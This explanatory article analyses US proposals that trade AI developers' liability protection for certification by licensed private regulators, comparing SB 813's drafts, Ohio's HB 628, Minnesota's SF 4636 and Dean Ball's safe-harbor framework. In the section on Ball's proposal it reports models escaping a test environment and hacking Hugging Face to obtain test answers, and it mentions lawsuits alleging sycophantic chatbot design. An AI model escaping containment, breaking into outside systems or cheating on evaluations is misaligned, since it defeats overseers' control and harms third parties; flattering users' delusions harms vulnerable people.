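# Liability protection for AI developers in exchange for certification by private regulators

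## The proposed exchange and the liability law it would change

Under several US proposals, AI developers who volunteer for safety checks by a government-licensed private organization would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems cause. California legislators considered one such bill, SB 813, in 2025. It stalled that session, and its sponsor, the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, began working to bring refined versions to California and other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Bills call the licensed organization a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) or an independent verification organization (IVO); the term "private regulator" covers both.

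Suppose a developer sells access to a model that writes code. An intruder uses it to write a program that shuts off the refrigeration in a food warehouse, and the stock spoils. Nobody finds the intruder, so the warehouse owner sues the developer, arguing that the model should have refused the request. Today the owner can win by persuading a court that the developer was careless and that the carelessness led to the loss. Now suppose that a private regulator had examined the developer a year earlier and certified the model. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the certificate was valid on the day the food spoiled, however good the owner's evidence of carelessness. Under milder versions, the owner could still win but would need more proof.

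Much of the idea comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a fellow at Fathom. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a narrower protection than SB 813's. It would cover only harm that users cause by misusing a model, as the intruder did.

### Who licenses whom

The government licenses private regulators, which then certify developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes how this would work under SB 813. An organization seeking a license would send the state attorney general a plan for auditing developers and handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan would also specify which risks and incidents developers would have to disclose to the organization, and how large a change to a model would require a new certificate.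 The attorney general would judge the plan's rigor, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could reject the plan but not rewrite it.

A private regulator's license would run for three years. The attorney general could revoke it sooner if the regulator's plan turned out to be misleading, if the regulator systematically ignored the plan or lost its independence, if technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a system it had certified caused significant harm.

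The private regulator would certify that a developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. It would also have to decertify any model or application that failed to meet its requirements. The committee's staff listed no power for the attorney general to cancel an individual certificate, so the state could act on developers only through the private regulator's license. Participation is voluntary, so the state could not keep a developer in the system, and a company that dislikes the standards could stay out and face ordinary liability. Ball would have government license several private regulators so that they compete with one another and with existing law.

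The SB 813 defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. The developer could not have used it against the warehouse owner if the certificate had lapsed the week before the food spoiled, but still could have if the model had been decertified the week after.

Many lawsuits also involve a deployer, a business that uses a model or offers it to others, such as a hospital with a diagnostic chatbot. The SB 813 defense attached to the certified model rather than to a particular defendant, so a hospital sued over that model could probably have raised it too.

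### Negligence, defects and the burden of proof

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Most tort law in the United States is state law, and its main doctrine is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. California's civil code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person brought the harm on themselves.

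To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damages, each as more likely true than not. The warehouse owner would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers whom its users might harm. The developer might have breached that duty by releasing the model without filters that a reasonable developer would have installed. For causation, the owner would need to show that working filters would have stopped the intruder, and that the spoiled stock was a foreseeable enough result of leaving them out. Damages are the value of the stock. Causation could well be the hardest to prove, since a skilled intruder might have written the program unaided or used another company's model.

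Under strict liability, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, though the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect may be in manufacture (one bottle in the batch has a crack), in design (every bottle is too thin) or in missing warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. The second test comes close to asking whether the designer was careful, so liability for design defects is not fully strict.

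A certificate is evidence that a developer took care, so it helps in a negligence suit, where the developer's care is in dispute. It helps much less in a strict liability suit, where that care may be irrelevant, unless legislators make the certificate a bar to liability under any legal theory, as SB 813 would have done for personal injury and property damage.

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, and recklessness is going ahead in conscious disregard of a serious risk. Legislatures that grant immunity often withhold it from people who were grossly negligent or reckless. SB 813 made an exception only for intentional misconduct, so a reckless developer could apparently still have relied on its certificate.

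Two procedural devices recur in the bills. An affirmative defense is a fact, such as a missed filing deadline, that defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defendant must prove it. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must accept until the other side brings enough evidence against it. California courts already apply one that favors plaintiffs: if a defendant broke a safety law and thereby caused the kind of injury the law exists to prevent, the court presumes negligence, and the defendant may then try to show that it acted reasonably. A presumption that certified developers took due care would instead favor the defendant, and the plaintiff would have to bring the evidence to rebut it.

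Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in their analysis of SB 813 that liability gives people some recourse when others injure them, and that the risk of liability makes people act reasonably toward those to whom they owe a duty. A certificate that ends the warehouse owner's suit affects both compensation and deterrence. The owner absorbs the loss, and the developer has less reason to worry about what a jury may think later and more reason to satisfy the private regulator now.

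### Where the courts stand in late 2026

How much a developer should be willing to do for liability protection depends on how much liability it faces without it, which US courts have not settled despite many lawsuits. By early September 2026, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faced more than 50 lawsuits alleging psychological harm, injury or death among users or people around them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). More have followed against both OpenAI and Google.

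Most of the strict liability claims depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts were long reluctant to treat software as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The leading ruling the other way came in May 2025, from a federal court in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, an app on which people converse with invented characters. The judge let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

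The judge treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect arises from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product*. Later plaintiffs have tried to frame their claims as design defects. A missing age check would presumably qualify, while an ugly opinion voiced by a character would not. Much of what people complain about in chatbots is harder to classify. For example, a model's flattery of a user's delusions could be seen as a design flaw or as expression.

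*Garcia* will not resolve the question, because the parties agreed to settle. The judge had also been cautious about whether chatbot output is protected speech, a question that *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* lists as unresolved. According to the blogger scenarica in *the warning label*, the settlement was part of a package across four states and came before any appeals court had reviewed the product ruling. The best-known decision on the point is therefore one trial judge's ruling on whether a complaint could proceed, made before anyone had proved a defect, and it does not bind other courts.

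The largest group of cases on the same question is in San Francisco, where a California Superior Court judge granted a petition on February 3, 2026 to coordinate the suits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. There are twelve cases, and the motion behind the order discussed eight of them. Five of the eight were wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and four relied on negligence per se, which uses the violation of a statute to establish carelessness. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say OpenAI hurried ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and that its "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thinking.

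A related suit in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and its claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the case because the parallel state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling also did not address the merits.

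Developers still dispute that their AI systems are products. In a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

The law is even less settled when a user harms someone else, the situation Ball's protection addresses. Tort law imposes no general duty to control other people or warn their victims, though it makes exceptions for certain relationships (California has applied one to psychotherapists since 1976). A deliberate crime can also break the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. OpenAI relies on these rules in suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's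 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, also arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Months earlier, the company had debated whether to tell the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to Harrison Dupré, it deactivated the account instead, and the shooter opened another. Surviving teachers and students filed thirty of the suits brought by early September. If a court finds that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, what its staff knew will weigh heavily in deciding whether the harm was foreseeable.

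Whether the protection would cover these cases also depends on its scope. Most of the San Francisco plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed the person using it, in more or less ordinary use. Ball's protection for misuse might not cover such claims, though a developer could argue that the user had broken its terms of service. SB 813 would have covered them, since it applied to personal injury generally.

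Some of the most expensive litigation may fall outside the exchange. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. Ball would leave consumer protection law alone, and a state's claim of deception is not a claim for personal injury or property damage, so a certified developer would probably still have to answer such suits. The sums can be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on its social networks. Defamation claims are also hard to fit within SB 813's terms, because they concern damage to reputation. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck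 pursue Google over false accusations that its chatbot allegedly produced (Claims Journal, 2026).

The underlying liability law is unsettled, and people disagree about whether to offer developers protection from it in exchange for certification. Ball and Fathom support this exchange because they think legal protection will bring developers under expert oversight. Defenders of tort law would keep full liability and let courts decide, case by case, how much weight to give a developer's safety checks. Others would make oversight compulsory and keep ordinary liability, giving developers nothing in return.

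## How bills have written the protection and what each version does in court

Lawmakers in three states have written the protection in five main ways. In the strongest version, a certificate ends the injured person's suit. In the weakest, a jury hears that an audit took place and decides how much it matters. Both come from California's SB 813, which its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, rewrote several times before it became law. The bill stalled in 2025, returned in January 2026, and became law on September 9. The protections in Ohio's HB 628 and Minnesota's SF 4636 are between these two in strength.

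An invented case helps to compare the versions. A company sells an app that gives advice on home repairs, and a private regulator has certified it for the risk of physical injury from bad advice. Months later the company updates the underlying model. It tested every earlier update with a set of safety questions, but this time a manager forgets to schedule the test. The old version told people to shut off the circuit breaker before rewiring a ceiling light, but the new one tells a homeowner that turning off the wall switch is enough. The homeowner gets a shock, falls off a ladder and breaks a hip. Nobody at the company knew about the bad advice or lied to the private regulator.

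The homeowner's lawyer obtains the test records, and an expert testifies that the skipped questions would have exposed the error. Under ordinary negligence law the homeowner has a good case, because the company owed its users reasonable care and skipped a routine precaution that would have prevented the injury.

The company can rely on its certificate only if the certificate still covers the updated app. This example assumes the update was too small to need a new certificate. If it had needed one, the homeowner could argue that the private regulator had certified a different product, and the company might lose its protection under any draft that depends on a certificate.

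### A certificate that ends the case

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney replaced the whole text on March 26. The new liability clause, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), made certification at the time of the injury an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

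Under this draft, the company defeats the homeowner's claim by producing its certificate, regardless of what is in the test records. This applies even to a claim that the app was a defective product.

The homeowner also could not sue others, such as a hardware chain that offers the app to its customers. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee read the clause as protecting deployers and even end users, and described the result as "near total immunity".

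The certificate would apparently protect the company even if an engineer had noticed the advice about the wall switch and the managers had released the update anyway to meet a deadline, because they did not intend to hurt anyone.

### Two kinds of presumption

The next three drafts use a rebuttable presumption instead of a defense. Courts recognize two kinds of presumption, which differ in what happens after the other side brings evidence.

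Suppose an insurer must prove it notified a customer that it was canceling a policy. It shows that it mailed a letter to the right address, and the law presumes that a properly mailed letter arrives. The customer testifies that no letter came. One kind of presumption vanishes at this point (lawyers compare it to a bursting bubble). The jury weighs the mailing records against the testimony, and the insurer must still persuade the jury that the letter arrived. The other kind stays in effect and shifts the burden of proof to the customer, who must persuade the jury that the letter did not arrive. If the jurors find the two sides equally believable, the insurer loses under the first kind and the customer loses under the second.

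California's Evidence Code contains both kinds of presumption. The presumption that a mailed letter was received disappears once the other side offers enough evidence that it wasn't, while the presumption that a defendant who broke a safety law was negligent shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

A presumption of due care helps a certified developer less than either kind of presumption helped the insurer, because the insurer had something to prove and the developer usually doesn't. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff already carries the burden of proof. A vanishing presumption would make the plaintiff bring evidence of carelessness, and a burden-shifting one would make the plaintiff persuade the jury of it, but ordinary law already requires both. Either kind therefore changes little unless the legislature also raises the standard of proof or changes what the plaintiff has to prove.

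Certification might still help a developer in two situations. If the company had broken a safety statute, the homeowner would normally benefit from a presumption of negligence, which a competing presumption of due care might weaken. A certificate might also help a developer win before trial against a plaintiff who has not yet found any evidence. Both advantages are much smaller than immunity.

### Ohio: proof of a broken bargain

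Ohio's bill raises the standard of proof and also changes what the plaintiff must prove. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a court presumes that the defendant is not liable for personal injury or property damage if three conditions hold:

- A licensed private regulator had certified the model or application by the time of the injury, and the certificate was still in force.
- The injury arose from a risk that the private regulator had a license to check and did check.
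- The product belonged to the market segment, if any, that the license covered.

The condition about risks prevents a certificate for one danger from protecting a developer from suits over another. The attorney general must name the risks in each license. If the private regulator had checked the home-repair app only for weak cybersecurity, the presumption would not apply to an electric shock, and the homeowner would have an ordinary negligence case. In this example, the regulator did check for physical injury from bad advice, so the presumption applies.

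To overcome it, the homeowner needs clear and convincing evidence. This standard lies between the usual civil one, more likely than not, and the criminal one, beyond a reasonable doubt. Ohio already requires it for punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The homeowner must meet it on two points: that the company committed at least one of six listed failings, and that the failing was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, an explanation for Ohio legislators, lists the failings:

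- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtaining certification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- not adhering to representations made to the private regulator
- not meeting a condition on which the certification expressly depended
- not disclosing newly identified risks, known shortcomings in safeguards, material changes in risk, or other information the private regulator required
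- not carrying out corrective action that the private regulator prescribed

The list does not include ordinary negligence. If the company never told the private regulator how it would test updates, and the regulator never required any testing, the homeowner probably loses, no matter how strong the proof that the company was careless.

The homeowner's best argument is that the company broke a promise to the private regulator. Suppose the company said during certification that it would run its safety questions on every update. It failed to adhere to that representation when it skipped the test, even if it was sincere when it made the promise. Causation is fairly simple to prove, because the expert can testify that the promised test would have caught the error. The same argument works if the private regulator made testing an express condition of the certificate.

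Nondisclosure would be harder to argue. Under HB 628, an organization seeking a license must propose rules on what developers have to disclose, including risks that result from modifying a model after certification, so most certificates would probably come with some duty to report changes. In the list of disclosures, the word "known" applies to shortcomings of safeguards but not to material changes in risk. The homeowner could therefore argue that the company had to report this change even though nobody had noticed it. A court might answer that the company could not disclose what it did not know. Even if the court agreed with the homeowner, causation would be difficult to prove. The homeowner would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that a report would have led the private regulator to find the bad advice and have it corrected before the accident.

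All this depends on documents that the homeowner has probably never seen. The bill provides for publishing private regulators' annual reports only in redacted form, and those reports don't have to include what a particular company promised, so the homeowner would have to get the certification file through the court's disclosure process. HB 628 requires private regulators to keep the records behind their annual reports for ten years, which may help.

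For conduct short of recklessness, HB 628 makes a company liable for breaking its agreement with the private regulator, and no longer for a lack of reasonable care alone. A company that keeps its promises is protected even if it promised very little, as long as it can find a private regulator willing to certify it on those terms. The attorney general is supposed to prevent this by licensing only private regulators whose plans are adequate. Private regulators can change their requirements by notifying the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change.

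Deployers may be even better protected than developers. Any defendant can invoke the presumption, and the listed failings are things that "the defendant" did. A hardware chain that offers the app may never have dealt with the private regulator, so it would have no promises to break or corrective orders to ignore. The homeowner would probably have to prove that the chain was at least reckless.

A homeowner who rebuts the presumption must still prove negligence or a defect in the usual way. That should not be difficult for someone who has already proved by clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a promise to test.

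HB 628 also requires the attorney general to revoke a private regulator's license if a product it certified causes material harm of the type the regulator was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general may first give the regulator a chance to fix the problem. Under a literal reading, the regulator could lose its license over one serious injury even if the company owes the victim nothing.

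### Minnesota: a presumption without instructions

The liability clause in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) has nearly the same three conditions as Ohio's, including the limit to risks that the private regulator checked. But it has no list of failings, no standard of proof and no account of how a plaintiff could rebut the presumption.

The courts would have to fill the gap, and Minnesota's rules of evidence provide a default. Unless a statute says otherwise, a presumption requires the other side to produce evidence against it but does not shift the burden of proof. The presumption would then be of the vanishing kind, and the homeowner's test records and expert testimony should be enough to remove it. The suit would continue as an ordinary negligence case, which the homeowner could well win.

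The company could plausibly reply that presumptions usually concern facts, such as whether a letter arrived, but SF 4636 presumes the legal conclusion that the defendant is not liable, and it is not obvious what evidence contradicts a conclusion. The company could add that legislators are unlikely to have set up a licensing system and a clause headed "limited liability" to change almost nothing. A judge who agreed would have to invent a standard like the one Ohio's drafters wrote out, and most judges would probably prefer the default rule. Still, the first developers to seek certification in Minnesota could not have been sure how much protection they would get.

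The presumption concerns liability in general, so it would also apply if the homeowner claimed that the app was a defective product. To rebut it, the homeowner would then need evidence of a defect rather than carelessness.

### SB 813 after the April 2025 hearing

At the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on SB 813 on April 29, 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption. The text printed on May 1 presumed "reasonable care", which is equivalent to the "due care" in the committee's draft. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

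This wording fits the kind of presumption that vanishes. Once the homeowner's lawyer gives the judge the test records and the judge finds that they point to a lack of care, the presumption is gone. The jury then decides by the usual standard whether the company was negligent. The company can still show the jury its certificate, but the certificate has no special legal force. A strict judge might have read the clause as an instruction to weigh the evidence before dropping the presumption, though the text gave no standard for doing so.

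The amended clause was also narrower than the original. It covered only claims against developers, so the hardware chain would have had no presumption in its favor. It concerned only reasonable care, so it would not have helped the developer against a strict liability claim, which the homeowner could have brought if the court accepted that the app was a product and that its bad advice was a design defect.

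This version seems to have offered developers little in most cases. A plaintiff could remove the presumption with evidence of carelessness, and would normally lose without such evidence anyway. The Appropriations Committee's staff nevertheless called it a shield against liability. They also warned that the presumption might encourage additional claims, which would make more sense if it favored plaintiffs.

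### SB 813 as signed

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed has an evidence clause for suits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. It makes the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law contains neither a defense nor a presumption.

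Evidence is relevant if it helps to prove or disprove something in dispute. If the home-repair company had undergone a qualifying audit, the judge could not exclude the audit as irrelevant, and the company could not argue that the audit decided the case. The jury would hear that an independent auditor had examined the app and that the company later skipped a test. The homeowner would have a good chance of winning, because an audit of the old version is weak evidence of care in releasing the new one. The audit might even help the homeowner if the auditor had noted with approval that the company tested every update, because that would show the company knew what a careful release involved.

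Courts could probably have admitted such evidence without the new law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that a company could argue that it had met its duty by complying with a private regulator's standards. The clause mostly confirms this and rules out the extremes. It covers suits over harm, including lost money or a ruined reputation, while the earlier drafts covered only personal injury and property damage.

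The law is less clear about which audits the evidence clause covers. In July 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to publish safety standards, and the clause referred to audits under a standard "published" under the law. By late August the bill no longer included the commission, and the clause referred to a standard "identified" under the law. The state's Government Operations Agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for private regulators, and must convene working groups to help identify standards. But the law does not plainly require the agency to publish a list of the standards it identifies, so litigants may argue over whether a given audit followed an identified standard.

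The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to giving undefined standards a role in litigation. It also warned that the clause could turn voluntary audits into something companies are expected to have. A lawyer might tell a jury that a careful company would have hired an auditor. Under the law, failure to comply with a standard cannot by itself create liability, but a lawyer could still make the point as part of a larger case. The final SB 813 might therefore slightly increase the risk of losing a lawsuit for companies that don't participate.

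The law also no longer includes the certificate. The agency will designate private regulators that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, under rules meant to keep them independent, but companies need not hire them, and their approval of a model has no consequence under the law. The agency must also post a notice that publishing its criteria is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency then has another year to write its application requirements and criteria, so the evidence clause may have little to apply to before 2028.

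### When and why SB 813 lost its presumption

SB 813 passed by wide margins, but only after the liability protection had been removed. The dates and votes below come from the action history and analyses that CalMatters collects.

| Date | Step | Vote | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | McNerney replaces the original text | – | Affirmative defense |
| April 29, 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it with amendments | 10–0 | Presumption of reasonable care |
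| May 23, 2025 | Senate Appropriations Committee holds the bill | – | Presumption of reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | McNerney amends the bill | – | None stated |
| January 22, 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it | 5–2 | None stated |
| January 27, 2026 | Senate passes it | 31–7 | None stated |
| July 1, 2026 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it with amendments | 11–2 | Relevant but not conclusive |
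| August 13, 2026 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 | Relevant but not conclusive |
| August 30, 2026 | Assembly passes it | 67–6 | Relevant but not conclusive |
| August 30, 2026 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 37–0 | Relevant but not conclusive |
| September 9, 2026 | Newsom signs it | – | Relevant but not conclusive |

McNerney's amendments of January 5, 2026 removed the presumption. By then the bill had been stalled for more than seven months. The Senate Appropriations Committee had put it on the suspense file in May 2025 and then declined to release it. The suspense file is a list of bills with significant costs that the committee decides on in batches, usually without giving reasons.

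None of the committee analyses explains the deletion. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), prepared four days before the Senate vote, describes the state commission that the bill would by then have created but does not mention that the liability clause had been removed. Its cost section still warns about the effect of "a rebuttable presumption" on the courts, repeating the Appropriations Committee's estimate from the previous May. The final floor analysis in August contains the same outdated passage, so anyone who read only the cost estimates would have thought the presumption was still in the bill.

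Before the earlier change from a defense to a presumption, the Judiciary Committee's staff had argued that immunity would weaken developers' incentive to take care. They wrote that McNerney agreed to the amendments in response to the concerns in their analysis.

The evidence for why the clause was deleted in January is only circumstantial. A coalition of consumer and children's groups had urged McNerney to remove the liability shield altogether, and the Consumer Attorneys had also opposed it. Softening it had not been enough to get the bill out of the Appropriations Committee. The committee's staff estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 and that the presumption could cost the courts hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. Removing the clause addressed both this cost and the main objection from plaintiffs' lawyers.

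The lists of opponents fit this explanation. In late January 2026, the Consumer Attorneys and the consumer groups were still listed as opponents. By July they were gone and the remaining opponents were business groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). But McNerney had changed much else by then, so the deletion may not have been the only reason they left the list. He may also have decided that such a weak presumption was not worth defending.

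After the deletion, the January text still had private regulators certify products and make sure that developers exercised "heightened care", but a certificate no longer had any effect in court. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the framework lacked clear incentives. In June McNerney rebuilt the bill around voluntary standards for auditors. The Assembly privacy committee added the evidence clause on July 1 as part of a group of changes. Its staff attributed the changes to feedback from interested parties but did not name who had asked for the clause. Fathom, which had sponsored SB 813 when it offered near-total immunity, still supported the bill in August.

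### Where the Ohio and Minnesota bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law. Representative Ty Mathews introduced HB 628 in Ohio on December 11, 2025, and the House sent it to its Technology and Innovation Committee in February 2026. The committee heard from Mathews on March 3 and from Lauren Wilson of Fathom on March 11, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* lists no committee report or floor vote, and in July 2026 FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* still listed the February referral as the last action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current General Assembly ends on December 31, 2026, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Passage in the remaining weeks would be very fast for a bill still in its first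 committee.

Minnesota's SF 4636 has probably lapsed. The legislature posted it on March 24, 2026, less than two months before the regular session had to end, and unfinished bills do not carry over into the legislature that meets in 2027. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September, McNerney's office called it the first law of its kind in the country, which also suggests that Minnesota had not enacted its own licensing system that spring.

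## The case for trading protection for oversight

Supporters of the exchange think nobody now responsible for AI safety is well placed to handle it, because government agencies move slowly, juries lack expertise, and developers would be judging their own work. A licensed private regulator could hire specialists, revise its standards as the technology changes, and inspect a company before anything goes wrong. Developers may not volunteer for this oversight without an incentive, which protection from lawsuits would provide.

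### What Ball proposed

Ball set out a detailed version in April 2025. It has seven parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. Developers may opt in. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one once a year.
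3. Certified developers get a safe harbor, meaning protection on stated conditions, from all tort liability for harm that results from misuse by others.
4. The commission periodically audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private regulator can revoke the safe harbor of a developer that does not comply.
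7. The commission can revoke the license of a private regulator that was itself negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Under Ball's proposal, a developer would stay liable for harm from its own use of a model. His example is an OpenAI model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people online. Something similar has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describe the incident in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). No customer had misused the models, so Ball's safe harbor would not have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face.

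Ball favors overseeing whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and a rule tied to a particular model soon goes out of date. This would probably avoid disputes that could arise under SB 813's 2025 text over whether a certificate still covers a model after an update.

Companies that can choose their regulator may choose the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is to remove protection from every developer under a private regulator whose license the commission revokes, including developers that did nothing wrong. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax, but only if the commission is willing to revoke licenses. If most large developers used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commissioners might look for a milder response.

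Ball would also accept weaker protection. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, developers would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Alternatively, a presumption could replace the safe harbor and cover every kind of tort claim. Ball expects some developers might then decline to join, which seems likely because a presumption of care adds little to a defendant's position in an ordinary negligence case.

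### The home-repair app under Ball's rule

Ball's rule would not protect the home-repair company from a suit by the homeowner who fell off the ladder. The homeowner asked an ordinary question and followed the answer. Because nobody misused the app, the suit would go ahead under ordinary negligence law, and the company would probably lose.

Suppose a customer asks the app how to wire a metal gate to shock the neighbor's teenagers, who keep cutting through the yard. The old version refused such requests, but the new one explains what to do. The safety questions that the manager forgot to schedule would have revealed the change. One of the teenagers is seriously burned. The customer is liable but has no savings, and insurance rarely pays for deliberate harm, so the family sues the company.

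Without a safe harbor, the family would have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty to strangers and that the customer's crime was foreseeable. If the court agreed, the skipped test would be good evidence of carelessness. Under Ball's rule, the certificate defeats the claim unless the family can show recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. One forgotten test after a long record of testing looks like ordinary carelessness, so the company would probably win. It would probably lose if managers had known that the new version answered such requests and released it anyway, or if they had lied to the private regulator about testing. Breaking a sincere promise to test every update could defeat the presumption in Ohio's bill, but it would not be deceit. The private regulator could revoke the safe harbor for noncompliance, though Ball does not say whether revocation would apply to an earlier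 injury.

Many cases would be less clear, because Ball does not define misuse. Suppose the app's terms of service allow only personal use, but a handyman follows its bad advice while working on a client's house and the client gets a shock. The handyman broke the terms but meant no harm and asked the kind of question the app is meant to answer. If any breach of the terms counts as misuse, developers can widen their protection by writing narrow terms. A legislature could prevent this by limiting misuse to deliberate wrongdoing, which would still cover the cyberattacks and frauds that Ball mainly has in mind.

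### Why Ball would keep misuse out of the courts

Ball objects to holding developers of the most advanced models liable for what their customers do. He still thinks tort law suits most harm done by people and businesses using AI, and he values judges' ability to adapt the law to injuries as they occur.

Part of the objection is about cost and predictability. Courts had made it easier to sue manufacturers, and by the 1980s makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment were struggling to get insurance. Ball notes that about half of the money from tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. But Ball's safe harbor, unlike the vaccine program, has no fund to pay victims, and the burned teenager would get nothing from the developer. The comparison is a better argument for compensating victims another way than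 for taking away their right to sue.

Ball's main argument is that AI will be a platform technology that underlies most other economic activity, as electricity, telephones and railroads do, and that the law largely protects the providers of such technologies when customers misuse them. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not if a burglar uses its electricity to run a drill. Ball argues that holding these companies liable for every misuse would come close to charging them for all the harm civilization does.

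The analogy is weak on control, because a phone company does not decide what anyone says on its calls, while AI developers train their models to refuse some requests and can monitor for abuse. Ball lists both kinds of safeguard among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. A model can also supply the specific help that makes a crime possible, such as working malicious code, while electricity gives a burglar the same general help it gives everyone else. A locksmith may be a closer comparison, since one who opens a house for a stranger without asking for proof of address might well have to pay for what the stranger steals.

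Ball's best answer is that he would still require developers to take precautions. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he ridiculed the idea that the public could simply sue the terrorist after a man-made pandemic, and said AI companies have some responsibility for mitigating well-known dangers. Under his plan, the private regulator would enforce that responsibility. He also points out that governments regulate many platform industries heavily, so their protection comes with oversight. A certified AI developer would be in a similar position, and one that refused certification would face ordinary liability. This is a fair reply, but the analogy supports the exchange only if private regulators are about as demanding as the bodies that oversee utilities.

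Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm. Ball thinks this limit fails when the product is intelligence, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He imagines a world of ape-like humans in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers full human intelligence, and starts selling the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone does with intelligence from then on.

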